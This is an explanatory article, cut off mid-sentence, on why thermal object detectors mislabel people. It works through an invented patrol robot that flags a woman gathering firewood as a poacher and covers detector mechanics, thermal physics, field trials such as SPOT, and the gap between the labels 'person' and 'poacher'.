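# How classifiers misidentify people under unfamiliar conditions: a thermal patrol robot that takes a person for a poacher

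## How a patrol robot turns heat into a label

An object detector is a program that finds things in an image and gives each one a label from a fixed list. Park rangers, schools and householders use detectors to search camera footage for threats. Developers train a detector on examples, and it makes more mistakes, such as labeling a harmless person as a threat, when conditions differ from those in the examples.

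Wildlife reserves already use detectors of this kind. Rediff's *How AI Is Transforming Wildlife Protection In Rajasthan* (2026) reports that the forest department of Rajasthan, India, is fitting its reserves with thermal and optical cameras. Officials say the system will alert staff immediately when it detects suspicious activity related to poaching. Daily Maverick's *How South Africans are using high-tech to rewrite the rules* (2026) reports that anti-poaching teams in South Africa's Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park rely on drones, AI and thermal cameras to find armed poachers in the dark.

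In this invented case, a robot with a thermal camera patrols the edge of a wildlife reserve. Its developers trained its detector on footage from dry-season nights. Every warm body in that footage was an animal, a ranger or a poacher, and those are the detector's only labels. At dawn after a night of rain, when the air is already warm, a woman from a nearby village is gathering firewood. She has a wet cloth wrapped around her head and shoulders and is carrying a pole. The robot sends the ranger post an alarm that reads "poacher, 0.976".

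### From heat image to alarm

The robot's detector follows a design that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls the design a leading choice for accurate detection in video surveillance. Bondi, Fang and colleagues also used it as the basis for SPOT, a real system that looks for poachers in thermal video from drones (*SPOT Poachers in Action*).

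The robot's thermal camera first measures the infrared radiation that reaches each point of its sensor and stores the result as a grid of brightness values, usually with warmer surfaces lighter. The woman appears as an upright pale patch. The wet cloth darkens its upper part, and the pole crosses it as a thin dark line.

Next the detector finds candidate boxes, rectangles that may contain something of interest. The early layers of its neural network turn the heat image into a feature map, a coarser grid in which each cell holds numbers that describe the pattern around one spot. A small additional network slides over this map. At each position it starts with nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, scores each one as object or not object, and adjusts its edges to fit. A typical map has about 2,400 positions and therefore about 21,600 boxes, but Ren and colleagues got accurate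 results while passing only 300 of them to the later stages. If none of those boxes contains the woman, the later stages cannot label her.

Girshick described those later stages in *Fast R-CNN* (2015). The detector cuts out the part of the feature map inside a box and shrinks it to a fixed size, such as seven cells by seven, by keeping the largest value in each region. Further layers turn this small grid into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the contents of the box. The label depends only on this vector, so two people whose boxes produce the same vector get the same label.

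From the feature vector the network computes one logit, or raw score, for each class. Each logit is a weighted sum: the network multiplies every number in the vector by a weight that belongs to the class, adds up the products and adds a constant. Suppose that the woman's box gets a logit of 1 for animal, 2 for ranger and 6 for poacher. Logits can be any size and have no obvious meaning on their own, so a function called softmax converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

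softmax score for poacher = e⁶ / (e¹ + e² + e⁶) = 403.43 / 413.54 = 0.976

The same calculation gives ranger 0.018 and animal 0.007 (the three scores add to exactly 1 before rounding). Because the function is exponential, a lead of four points over ranger becomes a ratio of about 55 to 1. The softmax calculation only compares the listed classes with one another, and a high score can be wrong. People often read the score as confidence, though, as if the robot were 97.6 per cent sure.

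In the last step, the robot raises an alarm for any box with a poacher score above a threshold, which its operators have set at 0.80. A lower threshold catches more poachers and produces more false alarms. Bondi and colleagues chose a low one for SPOT because they considered a missed poacher "extremely undesirable". The woman's score would raise an alarm even at a threshold of 0.95.

### How training sets the weights

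A network of this kind contains millions of weights, which training sets using examples that people have labelled. *Video Labeling for Automatic Video Surveillance in Security Domains* (Bondi, Kar and colleagues, 2017) describes how 13 recruited labellers marked thermal drone footage. A labeller drew a box around each animal or human and clicked on the box until its colour showed the right class, red for animals and blue for humans. A second person then reviewed the work. The network learns what a class means only from its labelled examples. If the people who label the robot's footage mark every stranger as a poacher, the network will learn to classify strangers as poachers.

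For each box, training compares the network's scores with the label and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. Girshick used the log loss, the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the labelled class. If the network scores a training box labelled ranger as animal 0.1, ranger 0.3 and poacher 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If the ranger score were 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11.

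A procedure called back-propagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the score for a wrong class, and the score minus 1 for the labelled class. In the ranger example, the slopes are +0.1 for animal, −0.7 for ranger and +0.6 for poacher, so the step pushes the ranger logit up and the other two down, poacher more than animal. Girshick's network took 40,000 such steps on the smaller datasets, each on 128 boxes from two images.

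Every training box carries one of the three labels, so the classifier never learns to answer "none of these", and softmax always divides a total of 1 among the same three classes. The woman is not an animal, a ranger or a poacher, so whichever class scores highest will be wrong. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues write in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) that such a network is "forced to choose" one of the classes it knows. They ran a standard detector on 30,000 computer-generated indoor images with 182 kinds of object, 100 of which were not among its training classes. At its best overall setting, the detector put one of its known labels on something else 18,331 times.

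Unlike most real detectors, the invented robot has no "background" class for boxes that contain nothing of interest. Girshick's design has one, but adding it probably would not stop the robot from labelling the woman a poacher. Girshick took his background examples from boxes that overlapped a labelled object by between 10 and 50 per cent (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together). Such examples train a network to reject badly placed boxes, but do little to lower the poacher score of a well-placed box around a new kind of person. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites experiments by Dhamija and colleagues in which leading detectors often gave unknown objects a known label with high confidence, even though their training had included a background class. If the robot had a background class and the woman's box got a logit of 3 for it, her poacher score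 would fall only from 0.976 to 0.93.

### Counting the mistakes

To judge how good a detector is, someone has to compare its alarms with what was actually there over many encounters, since one wrong alarm is too little evidence. The table gives invented counts for one season of the robot's patrols.

| Who or what the robot met | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poachers | 32 | 8 | 40 |
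| Harmless people | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Animals | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All encounters | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 32 of 80, or 40 per cent. Recall is the share of real targets that raise an alarm, here 32 of 40 poachers, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the robot flags, here 48 of 960, or 5 per cent. Studies of object detectors usually report precision and recall but not the false-positive rate, because an image contains a practically unlimited number of possible boxes with no object in them, and there is no natural way to count the ones a detector correctly ignored. The table avoids this problem by counting encounters.

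The robot's overall false-positive rate was 5 per cent, but it was much higher for people than for animals. The robot raised an alarm for 18 of 900 animals (2 per cent) and 30 of 60 harmless people (50 per cent). The overall rate is low because most of what the robot meets is wildlife.

The robot can make three kinds of error. First, it can miss a person, either by drawing no box around the body or by labeling it "animal". Home security cameras also mislabel people this way, and Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* mentions some that tagged humans as bears and turkeys. In the table, missing a poacher counts as a failure, but missing a villager counts as correctly raising no alarm. Second, the robot can take an animal for a person and send rangers out after an antelope. Third, it can take a harmless person for a poacher. In that case it has correctly located a person,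 but the rangers set out expecting an armed criminal. Eliminating all confusion between people and animals would not by itself prevent this third error, and might make it more common, because the robot would detect more people whom it could then mislabel.

### Sensor, label or conditions

The closest documented cases to the woman's involve other security systems. In October 2025, software from Omnilert, a company that searches school camera footage for guns, raised an alert outside Kenwood High School in Maryland over a student who had been eating a bag of Doritos. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the students' lawsuit alleges that police detained four teenagers at gunpoint and that the software had put the probability of a firearm at 90 per cent. School safety staff had already cancelled the alert. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged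 a clarinet* that ZeroEyes software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun at a Florida middle school, although its developers had trained it on images of more than 100 types of firearm.

These systems differ from the robot in what they label. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) stresses that Omnilert's alerts concern objects and not individuals, whereas the robot labels the woman herself. But the Kenwood case raises the same puzzle. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" and said that the system had responded as designed, the Baltimore Sun (2025) reported. Both statements can be true, because a detector can carry out every step correctly and still give the wrong answer. A search for a malfunction may therefore find nothing. Maryland's inspector general for education, whose findings Matthews summarises, traced the alert to a combination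 of the student's hand movements, the position of the object and the way it reflected light.

The robot's alarm about the woman has three possible sources, one of which is the sensor. A thermal camera records heat, and that may not include what distinguishes a woman with firewood from a man with a rifle. An experienced ranger could test this by looking at the same heat image. If the ranger cannot tell which it shows, a better classifier working from the same image will not help.

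The labels may also have caused the error. Whether someone is a poacher depends on their purpose and the law, and the robot has no label for a villager. If its labels had been "animal" and "person", it could have classified the same pixels correctly. The conditions are another possible cause. The training footage came from dry-season nights, and bodies and ground look different to the camera in a warm, wet dawn. If the same woman got a low poacher score in dry clothes on a dry-season night, the change in conditions would be the cause.

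These sources of error can act together, and each needs a different remedy: another sensor, another list of classes, or other training footage. The alarm would read "poacher, 0.976" in every case, so it can't be used to tell whether the sensor, the label or the unfamiliar conditions caused the error.

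## What a thermal camera can show of a person

A thermal camera records the warmth of a person's surface, but little of their clothing, face or equipment. How clearly the person stands out depends on the ground, plants and air around them.

### Emitted heat and contrast

Every object gives off electromagnetic radiation, and gives off more of it as it gets warmer. Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018), in *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras*, give 20 to 30 °C as the typical surface temperature of people and other warm-blooded animals. Surfaces in that range emit most strongly at wavelengths between 8 and 14 micrometres, a band known as the long-wave infrared. Because the radiation comes from the body itself, the camera needs no light. The power that a surface radiates is

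power = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the area of the surface, T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), σ is a physical constant, and ε is the emissivity, the surface's output as a share of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. Skin, cloth, soil and leaves all have emissivities above about 0.9, so their brightness mostly follows their temperature. Polished metal has a very low emissivity and works like a mirror in the infrared, so its brightness depends mainly on what it reflects.

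A person is visible only by contrast with the background. If a body's surface is at 30 °C and the ground is at 15 °C, the body radiates about 23 per cent more per square metre than the ground. If the ground is at 28 °C, the difference is less than 3 per cent. Ordinary thermal cameras can detect differences of about 0.05 °C between pixels, according to Burke and colleagues, but their readings of actual temperature may be off by 5 °C. A detector therefore can't simply look for things at body temperature.

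On a hot morning, the ground may warm until it emits as much infrared as the person does and the contrast vanishes, which is called thermal crossover. It can happen again in the evening as the ground cools, and between the two crossovers the person is darker than the ground. Burke and colleagues show how quickly contrast can fade by comparing images from two flights over the same terrain on one September day. Five people stand out clearly in the 08:00 image, but by 09:30 the ground was so warm that the people in the image are hard to distinguish from it.

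The display can also reverse light and dark. Warm surfaces appear lighter in "white-hot" mode and darker in "black-hot" mode, so the same person can look pale or dark without any change in heat. SPOT, the drone system for finding poachers, asks its user which mode the video is in and inverts every black-hot frame before detection. If the user answered wrongly, the network would receive black-hot images instead of the white-hot ones it needs.

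### Water, leaves and warm ground

Long-wave infrared can't pass far through liquid water, so the camera records the outer surface of a wet cloth and not the skin beneath it. Evaporation cools that surface quickly in dry air, and the cloth can become much colder than the person wearing it. In the warm, humid morning air around the woman, evaporation is slow and the cloth stays close to the air temperature, which is roughly that of the wet ground and leaves. Her head and shoulders may therefore fade into the background while her face, hands and lower body stay bright. The camera would then record a shorter and more broken outline than if her clothes were dry.

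Humid air also absorbs infrared and emits its own. Burke and colleagues calculated that, in cooler air at 50 per cent humidity, an object at 25 °C viewed from within 100 metres can appear up to half a degree colder than it is. In air warmer than the object, the object appears warmer than it is. An error of half a degree makes little difference on a cold night but can matter near crossover. They also calculated that thermal radiation travels about 10,000 times as far through thick fog as visible light before half of it scatters. Their model left out the larger droplets, so the real advantage is probably smaller. Condensation on the lens can also degrade the image.

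Leaves and branches block some of a person's radiation and add their own. When a leaf and a person share a pixel, the camera records roughly the average of their temperatures, weighted by the area each covers. In an example from Burke and colleagues, a target at 20 °C fills 30 per cent of a pixel and a background at 5 °C fills the rest, so the pixel reads 9.5 °C, much closer to the background than to the target.

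Rocks, bare soil and branches absorb heat from the sun during the day and release it for hours afterwards, so they can appear as warm patches about the size of a person and be mistaken for one. Cloud slows this warming and can lengthen the period in which people stand out.

### How many pixels a person fills

Suppose that a drone carries a thermal camera whose sensor has pixels 17 micrometres wide, behind a lens with a focal length of 19 mm. From a height of 120 m, looking straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

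120 m × 0.000017 m / 0.019 m = 0.107 m

Seen from above, a person is about 0.5 m across the shoulders and 0.3 m from front to back, and fills about 5 by 3 pixels.

A pixel width of 17 micrometres is realistic. The camera in Burke and colleagues' worked example has 640 by 512 pixels, a 13 mm lens and a published field of view of 45 by 37 degrees. With 17-micrometre pixels, its sensor would measure 10.9 by 8.7 mm, which gives those angles with that lens. The shorter lens covers more ground but makes people appear smaller. At 120 m, the same outline would fill only about 3 by 2 pixels.

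The Johnson criteria are a common rule of thumb for how much an observer can tell about an object from only a few pixels. They come from US Army research in the 1950s on how well observers could make out objects through night-vision devices, and are based on the number of pairs of dark and light lines the device can resolve across the object's smaller dimension. To succeed half the time, an observer needs about 1 pair to detect that something is there, about 4 to recognise its type (a person or a car, say), and about 6.4 to identify it more exactly. Each pair needs at least two pixels.

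The table uses these values to give the greatest distance at which each object would meet each criterion with the 17-micrometre pixels and the 19 mm lens.

| Task | Pixels needed | Person from above (0.3 m) | Standing person (0.5 m) | Pole (0.04 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 | 168 m | 279 m | 22 m |
| Recognise | 8 | 42 m | 70 m | 5.6 m |
| Identify | 12.8 | 26 m | 44 m | 3.5 m |

By this rule, the drone at 120 m could detect a person but not recognise one. A robot on the ground with the same camera could recognise the woman as a person from 70 m, but would have to come within about 6 m to recognise what she was carrying. The rule is probably too strict for long, thin objects, since an observer can also use their length and the way a person holds them. It also describes human observers, not neural networks. Still, over a wide range of distances, the camera shows a person clearly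 but the pole only as a line.

Blending weakens that line further. From 100 m, the 4 cm pole covers less than half the width of a pixel. If the pole is at 24 °C and the body behind it is at 30 °C, the blended pixel reads about 27.3 °C, so the recorded contrast is less than half the real one. A painted gun barrel of the same width and temperature would look almost the same. Burke and colleagues recommend relying on a target's measured temperature only when the target is at least 10 pixels across.

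### SPOT in the field

Few published systems have been used to detect poachers in thermal video under working conditions, and SPOT is the best documented of them. Its 2018 results show how hard the task was then. Bondi and colleagues had a team of students label every frame of 70 videos, and trained separate models for animals and poachers, using 4,183 frames for the poacher model. They started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, because consecutive video frames look too much alike to train one from scratch.

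The conservation programme AirShepherd then tried SPOT for 30 minutes at a training site in South Africa. More than half of SPOT's detections were wrong (a precision of 0.42), and it missed almost two-thirds of the labelled people (a recall of 0.37). AirShepherd's existing tool, with an expert adjusting its settings, had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.28.

SPOT did far worse on archive footage. Bondi and colleagues tested it on three older poacher videos, which they sorted by how large the people appeared. Even at SPOT's low threshold, recall was 0 for the smallest figures, 0.007 for the medium ones and 0.019 for the largest.

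Part of this failure may come from the scoring. A detection counted as correct only if its box and the labelled box shared at least half of the area they covered together. For a person who fills 5 by 3 pixels, a box of the right size placed one pixel too far right and one pixel too low shares only 8 of 22 pixels, or 36 per cent, and counts as a miss. These figures also score each frame separately, while rangers need only one good detection of a poacher over many seconds of video. A recall of 0.37 therefore does not mean that 63 per cent of poachers would escape notice, but one half-hour test provides too little data to show how many would.

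### The Tanzanian trials

In March 2017, researchers in western Tanzania measured what makes people hard to find by asking student volunteers to play poachers. The students stood or sat among the trees while a drone flew over at 70 and 100 m. Burke, Rashman and colleagues searched the footage with a simple program that used no neural network (*Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*, 2018). The program kept the hottest 1 per cent of pixels, discarded those that did not contrast with their neighbours, and looked for patches between 20 and 50 cm wide.

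The program found 77 to 100 per cent of the students on the two morning flights and 28 to 73 per cent in the evening. On the one mid-afternoon flight it found 3 of 23, or 13 per cent, and from 70 m it marked 187 candidates in all, although it may have counted some objects more than once. Hot rocks, warm ground and reflective branches caused the false alarms. Flying at 70 m instead of 100 m made no meaningful difference.

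In *Detecting 'poachers' with drones* (2019), Hambrecht, Brown and colleagues gave three people with no experience of the task images that evidently came from the same flights. These analysts found more people in the thermal images than in the colour ones. Tree cover had the largest effect on detection with the thermal camera. In the team's statistical model, the odds of detecting a person were about 12 times lower under complete cover than under open sky. Each 10 m of distance from the centre line of the drone's path cut the odds by about a third. Detection also varied with the analyst, but time of day had no significant effect.

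That last result seems to conflict with the program's poor afternoon score. But a real effect could easily go unnoticed in only seven flights, and human analysts, unlike a temperature threshold, can rule out a warm rock by its shape. Doull, Chalmers and colleagues ran a larger trial in the same area in March 2020, reported in *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones* (2021). They made 20 flights over five volunteers, nearly all at 50 m, with a thermal camera at dawn and dusk and a colour camera at midday. Five people and a trained Faster R-CNN detector then examined the same 1,400 images.

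This time, the people examining thermal images found significantly more volunteers at dawn than at dusk, when rocks and trees still held the day's heat. Dense canopy again hid people. Pointing the camera straight down worked better than tilting it, possibly because tilting put warm tree trunks in the way. Whether the volunteers were walking or standing made no difference, but the images were stills, which would hide most of the benefit of movement. Time of day had no significant effect on the software's results.

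The software's detection probability was 0.731 for thermal images, 0.137 for colour images and 0.558 for the two combined. The human analysts scored 0.69 for thermal and 0.396 for colour, so the software found slightly more of the volunteers in thermal images than the analysts did.

The software also raised 1,089 false alarms, compared with 226 from the human reviewers. About 97 per cent of the software's false alarms came from thermal images, and they were most common where rocks covered most of the ground. These counts imply a precision on thermal images of about 77 per cent for the software and 95 per cent for the reviewers. The software processed the images in a few minutes, while the manual analysis took about 35 hours.

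Every person in these trials was a volunteer playing a poacher, so the trials measure how well a system finds people, not whether it can tell a poacher from anyone else.

### Thermal detection in 2026

Researchers now often test detectors on HIT-UAV, a public set of thermal drone images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) gives its flight heights as 60 to 130 m and notes that people seen from the air occupy a few tens of pixels or fewer. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on this set. They tested it only on groups of frames that seemed to come from different recordings than the training frames. The detector found 54.5 per cent of the people, with 0.14 false alarms per frame.

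This can't be compared directly with SPOT's recall of 37 per cent, because the footage differs and Venkat and Anjali counted hits more leniently. At the false-alarm rate they report, a drone that processes two frames a second would produce about 17 false detections a minute, although a single warm rock could account for many of them. Venkat and Anjali work for a company that develops its own detector, which they report found only 10.4 per cent of the people. That makes their result for the standard detector more credible, since they had no commercial reason to overstate the standard detector's performance.

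Venkat and Anjali also found that the way researchers divide images between training and testing can inflate a detector's score. In the published division of HIT-UAV, frames from every group appear in both the training and the test images. An earlier version of the company's detector found 32.7 per cent of people under that division, but only 12.3 per cent when whole groups were kept for testing. They call this comparison exploratory, but it suggests that many published scores on the set overstate how well a detector would work on a drone flying somewhere new.

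Slower and closer flying gives better results. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier project by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, whose drone combined thermal images from many points along its path, which blurred the foliage but kept the person underneath sharp. It found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. But the drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and at only 1 metre per second, and the method works only on people who keep still and are warmer than their surroundings.

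A ground robot is usually much closer to people than these drones, so a person covers more pixels in its images. The invented robot did find the woman.

### Heat sources elsewhere in the view

Something hot elsewhere in the scene can also change a thermal image. A team led by Sara Rampazzi presented experiments on this at a security conference in 2026. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* reports their finding that heat sources can alter the picture through the camera's equalisation, calibration and lens. The sources may be part of the surroundings or someone may have placed them there, and nobody needs to touch or hack the camera.

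Equalisation fits a wide range of heat readings into the limited range of greys in an image. A camera usually adjusts it to each scene, so a fire at the edge of the view can change how bright a person appears even though the person's temperature is the same. Calibration corrects for small differences between the sensor's pixels, and an error in the correction can leave a light or dark patch where there is nothing warm or cold. Some radiation from a strong source can also scatter or reflect in the lens and land on the wrong part of the sensor.

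According to the University of Florida, such effects can hide a real person from a robot or create an obstacle that isn't there. The changes happen inside the camera, so the detector receives an image that is already wrong. Rampazzi's team developed filters that find and exclude suspicious readings in real time, but the filters need access to the camera's internal software, which manufacturers often keep secret. A cooking fire or a hot engine near the reserve could unintentionally change how a person appears to the patrol robot.

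### Adding a colour camera

A second sensor may separate two things that heat alone does not. *When One Modality Is Not Enough* (Markoff, Praschl and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a problem that resembles telling a pole from a rifle. The task was to tell male red deer from females by their antlers, a small detail from a drone 30 to 60 m overhead. The drone recorded colour and thermal video of the same animals in Austrian forests. For each picture of a deer, a network produced a feature vector of 1,280 numbers. The researchers trained one classifier on the colour vectors, one on the thermal vectors and one on both joined end to end. They then combined each classifier's predictions across an animal's clear frames by vote.

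The system correctly classified 25 of 26 animals with both sensors and 20 with either sensor alone. Every classifier got the 18 females and juveniles right, but so would a program that never classified an animal as male. The difference came entirely from the eight adult males. The system correctly classified two of them with colour alone, two with thermal alone, and seven with both.

The antlers explain much of the difference. In early summer, a covering of living skin keeps them warm, so they show in the thermal image. By September they have hardened and lost that warmth, and only the colour camera can show them. The combined classifier also recognised three males that both single-sensor classifiers had classified as female. No rule for combining the two separate results could have corrected those errors, so the classifier had to use both sets of measurements together.

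Matching tracks across the two cameras also removed false alarms. The detectors produced 94 tracks in total. Markoff and colleagues matched 60 of them into 30 pairs, one track from each camera, and every pair was a real animal. Only one of the 34 unmatched tracks was a real animal. A patrol robot could use the same check to rule out sun-warmed rocks, but it would risk ignoring people whom only one camera can record.

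A second sensor can also make results worse. When Markoff and colleagues classified species from unobstructed frames, accuracy was 97.5 per cent with colour alone and 90.4 per cent with colour and thermal together. Small roe deer looked like red deer in thermal images, so only 7.7 per cent of them were recognised from thermal alone, compared with 92.3 per cent from colour and 69.2 per cent from both. When obstructed frames were included, the combination was slightly more accurate overall. The test of males and females covered only 26 animals on four flights, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

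A colour camera could show bark, the weave of a wet cloth or the shape of a bundle of sticks, none of which has a distinct temperature, but it needs light. Hambrecht and colleagues found it too dark for usable colour images on several of their dawn and dusk flights in Tanzania. When the robot meets the woman at dawn, a colour camera might add little until the sun is higher, and by then the warming ground may have begun to weaken the thermal image.

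## Person, intruder and poacher: what the label claims

Even a perfect image of the woman would show only a person carrying a pole and some branches, not whether she is allowed to be there or what she means to do. The three labels that could apply to her, "person", "intruder" and "poacher", each depend on different facts.

| Label | What makes it true | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Having a human body | Shape, warmth, movement |
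| Intruder | Being somewhere without permission | Position, boundaries, permits |
| Poacher | Taking wildlife illegally, or trying to | Conduct, intent, the local law |

A licensed man who shoots an antelope during the hunting season is a hunter. If he does the same thing a day after the season ends, he is a poacher, but a camera would record the same scene. A poacher isn't necessarily an intruder either, since a guide who is allowed in the reserve can kill an animal illegally.

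The choice of label affects what rangers expect to find. *How AI Is Helping Combat Poaching Epidemics in Africa and Asia* (2021) reports that at least 1,000 rangers had died at work in the previous decade, as many as half of them killed by poachers. *Timely poacher detection and localization using sentinel animal movement* (de Knegt, Eikelboom and colleagues, 2021) describes shootouts between poachers and rangers as frequent. Rangers who receive a "poacher" alarm therefore have reason to arrive ready to shoot, whereas a "person" alarm would only give them reason to find out who was there.

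### What SPOT's labellers marked

Bondi and colleagues write that SPOT classifies what it finds as "poachers or animals", but its labellers had only two kinds of box, red for animals and blue for humans. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later account of the same system, describes the boxes as covering "any humans or animals". Labellers would have given a ranger or a villager in the footage the same blue box as a poacher.

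The labellers' instructions gave them no way to tell a poacher from an intruder or any other person. Bondi and colleagues told them that animals tend to be in herds, to have obvious animal shapes or to be much brighter than the rest of the scene, and that humans tend to be moving. This advice helps labellers tell humans from animals, but even that distinction was difficult to make. At first, five people labelled each video, and a box counted only if at least three of them had drawn it in about the same place. Two of the seven videos labelled this way ended up with no agreed boxes.

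Labeling every human a poacher may have been a reasonable shortcut, because drone crews flew at night over places where they expected poaching, and few other people may have had a reason to be there. But that inference comes from where and when the drone flew, not from anything in the image. If the same drone flew over a village path at dawn, the network would still label people poachers, without the circumstances that made the label plausible.

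The field test had a similar problem. AirShepherd ran it at a training site, so the "poachers" in the results were probably people taking part in an exercise.

Several of the same researchers later chose a more accurate name for the class, "human", in *BIRDSAI* (Bondi, Jain and colleagues). This dataset contains 48 thermal videos from AirShepherd's regular flights over protected areas in South Africa, Malawi and Zimbabwe, with about 34,000 boxes around people and 120,000 around animals. Renaming a class this way changes what a reader will conclude from an alarm, but it doesn't change the network's weights or scores, so accuracy stays the same.

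### Telling people from elephants by movement

A developer who cannot measure intent directly has to use a proxy, a measurable trait that stands in for it. Several proxies, such as heat outline, speed, time and place, together form a profile. The prototype ElSa, short for "elephant savior", uses a profile of movement. Anika Puri built it as a high-school student, mentored by Elizabeth Bondi-Kelly, who had led the work on SPOT.

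ElSa is meant to classify figures too small to show much shape, using their paths over many frames. Smithsonian magazine's *This Teenager Invented a Low-Cost Tool to Spot Elephant Poachers* describes how Puri extracted 516 series of movements by humans or elephants from the BIRDSAI videos. For each series, she measured traits such as speed, group size, turning radius and number of turns. She trained a classifier on 372 of them, 300 from elephants and 72 from humans, and tested it on the other 144.

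The published accuracy is just over 90 per cent. That figure means little if it counts humans and elephants together. If the test series had the same mix as the training series, a program that always answered "elephant" would be right about 81 per cent of the time. The result is more impressive if it is the share of human series that ElSa recognised.

The test also didn't require the model to find figures, because every series came from a figure that someone had already found and marked as human or elephant. Jasper Eikelboom, an ecologist who also works on poacher detection, told Smithsonian magazine that the model still needed a test on raw video. Puri claims a fourfold improvement by comparing her result with accuracies as low as 20 per cent for earlier methods. If those methods also had to find the figures, the comparison favours ElSa because its task was easier.

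Descriptions of the result also use different labels. Puri and Bondi (2021) call the task "Human vs Animal Detection" in the subtitle of *Space, Time, and Counts*. A project description from the Davidson Institute, which supports gifted students, gives 90.9 per cent accuracy at detecting humans. The abstract published by the Society for Science, which runs the science fair that Puri entered, says that the method "detected poachers with over 90% accuracy". The test could not support the claim about poachers, because BIRDSAI labels people only as human.

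The woman gathering firewood walks slowly, stops often and turns aside to pick up branches. A classifier like ElSa could easily tell her from an elephant. But a man checking a line of snares might move the same way, and a classifier trained only on humans and elephants would have no examples from which to learn to tell him from her.

### Using animals as sensors

Another approach is to monitor wildlife instead of people. Antelope and zebra run from humans, so if they suddenly flee, someone may be nearby. De Knegt and colleagues tested this in a fenced area of 12 square kilometres in Welgevonden Game Reserve, South Africa. They fitted 138 zebra, wildebeest, eland and impala with sensors that recorded position and body acceleration. Over seven months, park officials staged 57 intrusions, approaching on foot or by vehicle as poachers might. The researchers compared each intrusion with the same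 period one or two days earlier or later, when none was staged.

They computed 2,117 measures of movement, including speed, straightness, how closely a herd moved together, and whether animals entered habitat they normally avoided. Many of these compared an animal's behaviour with what was normal for that place, season and time of day, because animals in some parts of the reserve often move fast and straight even when undisturbed.

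A classifier then estimated how likely each animal was to be disturbed. It did rather poorly, with an average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, of 46 per cent. It did much better when the intruders were on foot (52 per cent) than when they were in a vehicle (14 per cent).

Combining data from the animals gave a clearer signal. A second model used the estimated probabilities of disturbance, whether animals with similar probabilities were close together, and how tightly the calm animals clustered. According to the paper's results table, this model detected 47 of the 57 intrusions and wrongly flagged 5 of the 57 controls, which gives a recall of 82 per cent, a precision of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 8.8 per cent. The paper's text gives a recall of 89.2 per cent and a precision of 82.6 per cent, which do not match the table. The system also located 54.2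 per cent of the intrusions it detected to within 500 metres.

All the "poachers" in this experiment were park officials with permission to be there. The system detected them because the animals reacted to people, regardless of why they were there. It would presumably detect a woman gathering firewood just as well. The test area contained no large predators, so lions might also set off alarms. De Knegt and colleagues expect that a future version could tell whether animals are fleeing people or predators, but they did not have the data to show it.

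Open Magazine's *Can Animal Panic Stop Poachers?* (2026) reports that scientists at the Okambara reserve in Namibia have been simulating poaching to record how different species respond. *Detection of Hidden Hostile/Terrorist Groups in Harsh Territories* proposed using animals' reactions to find terrorists in mountains and forests, though nobody had tested that system in the field. Both systems would raise an alarm when something disturbed the animals, and whether the alarm was labelled "poacher" or "terrorist" would depend on what the designers were looking for.

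### From recognising people to recognising poachers

If the robot never confused people with animals, its precision in the season counted earlier would rise only from 40 to 52 per cent (32 of 62 alarms), because the 30 false alarms about harmless people would remain. Perfect recognition of people would lead to correct recognition of poachers only if three further assumptions held.

One assumption is that poachers differ from other people in something the sensor records. This is true of some poachers, at some moments, with some sensors. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* describes a hidden camera in India's Dudhwa Tiger Reserve that photographed the same group on two nights, carrying a gun and knives. On the second night, one of them was carrying a dead deer. Few innocent explanations fit those pictures. But a poacher on the way to set snares may carry only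 wire, and a ranger may carry a rifle. Even a rifle would be hard for the robot to distinguish from the woman's pole at a distance.

The difference must also hold in other places and seasons. Being out after dark is a good sign of poaching in a reserve where nobody else goes out at night, but in one with a road to a village, the person may only be walking home from work. People may also need more firewood in cold weather, which would change who is near the boundary and when. De Knegt and colleagues had to record what was normal for their animals before they could recognise an abnormal movement. A profile of poachers would need a similar record of how local people normally move around the reserve.

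Finally, the training labels must record who really was a poacher. SPOT's labels did not, and better ones are hard to get. Developers could use arrests as labels. Mongabay's *This tiny camera aims to catch poachers before they kill* (2018) reports that a trial of hidden cameras in a Tanzanian game reserve photographed 40 intruders, "including poachers or trespassers", and led to the arrest of 13 suspects. Some of those suspects may have been innocent, and some of the intruders who were not arrested may have been poachers. A network trained on such labels would learn to predict whom rangers arrest. If its false alarms then led to arrests, those arrests could be added to the training data as examples of poachers. Convictions would be more reliable labels, but they would be fewer and come much later.

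If all three assumptions held, a good enough classifier could learn to recognise poachers. But recognising people well doesn't show that any of the assumptions holds, and a developer would have to check each one at every reserve.

### When few of the people are poachers

Even a classifier that had learned a real difference could be wrong most of the time because of the base rate, or how common the target is among everything the system examines.

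Suppose that a robot sees 1,000 people, of whom 50 are poachers. It has a recall of 90 per cent, so it raises an alarm for 45 of the poachers. Its false-positive rate is 10 per cent, so it also raises an alarm for 95 of the 950 harmless people. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or 32 per cent. In general,

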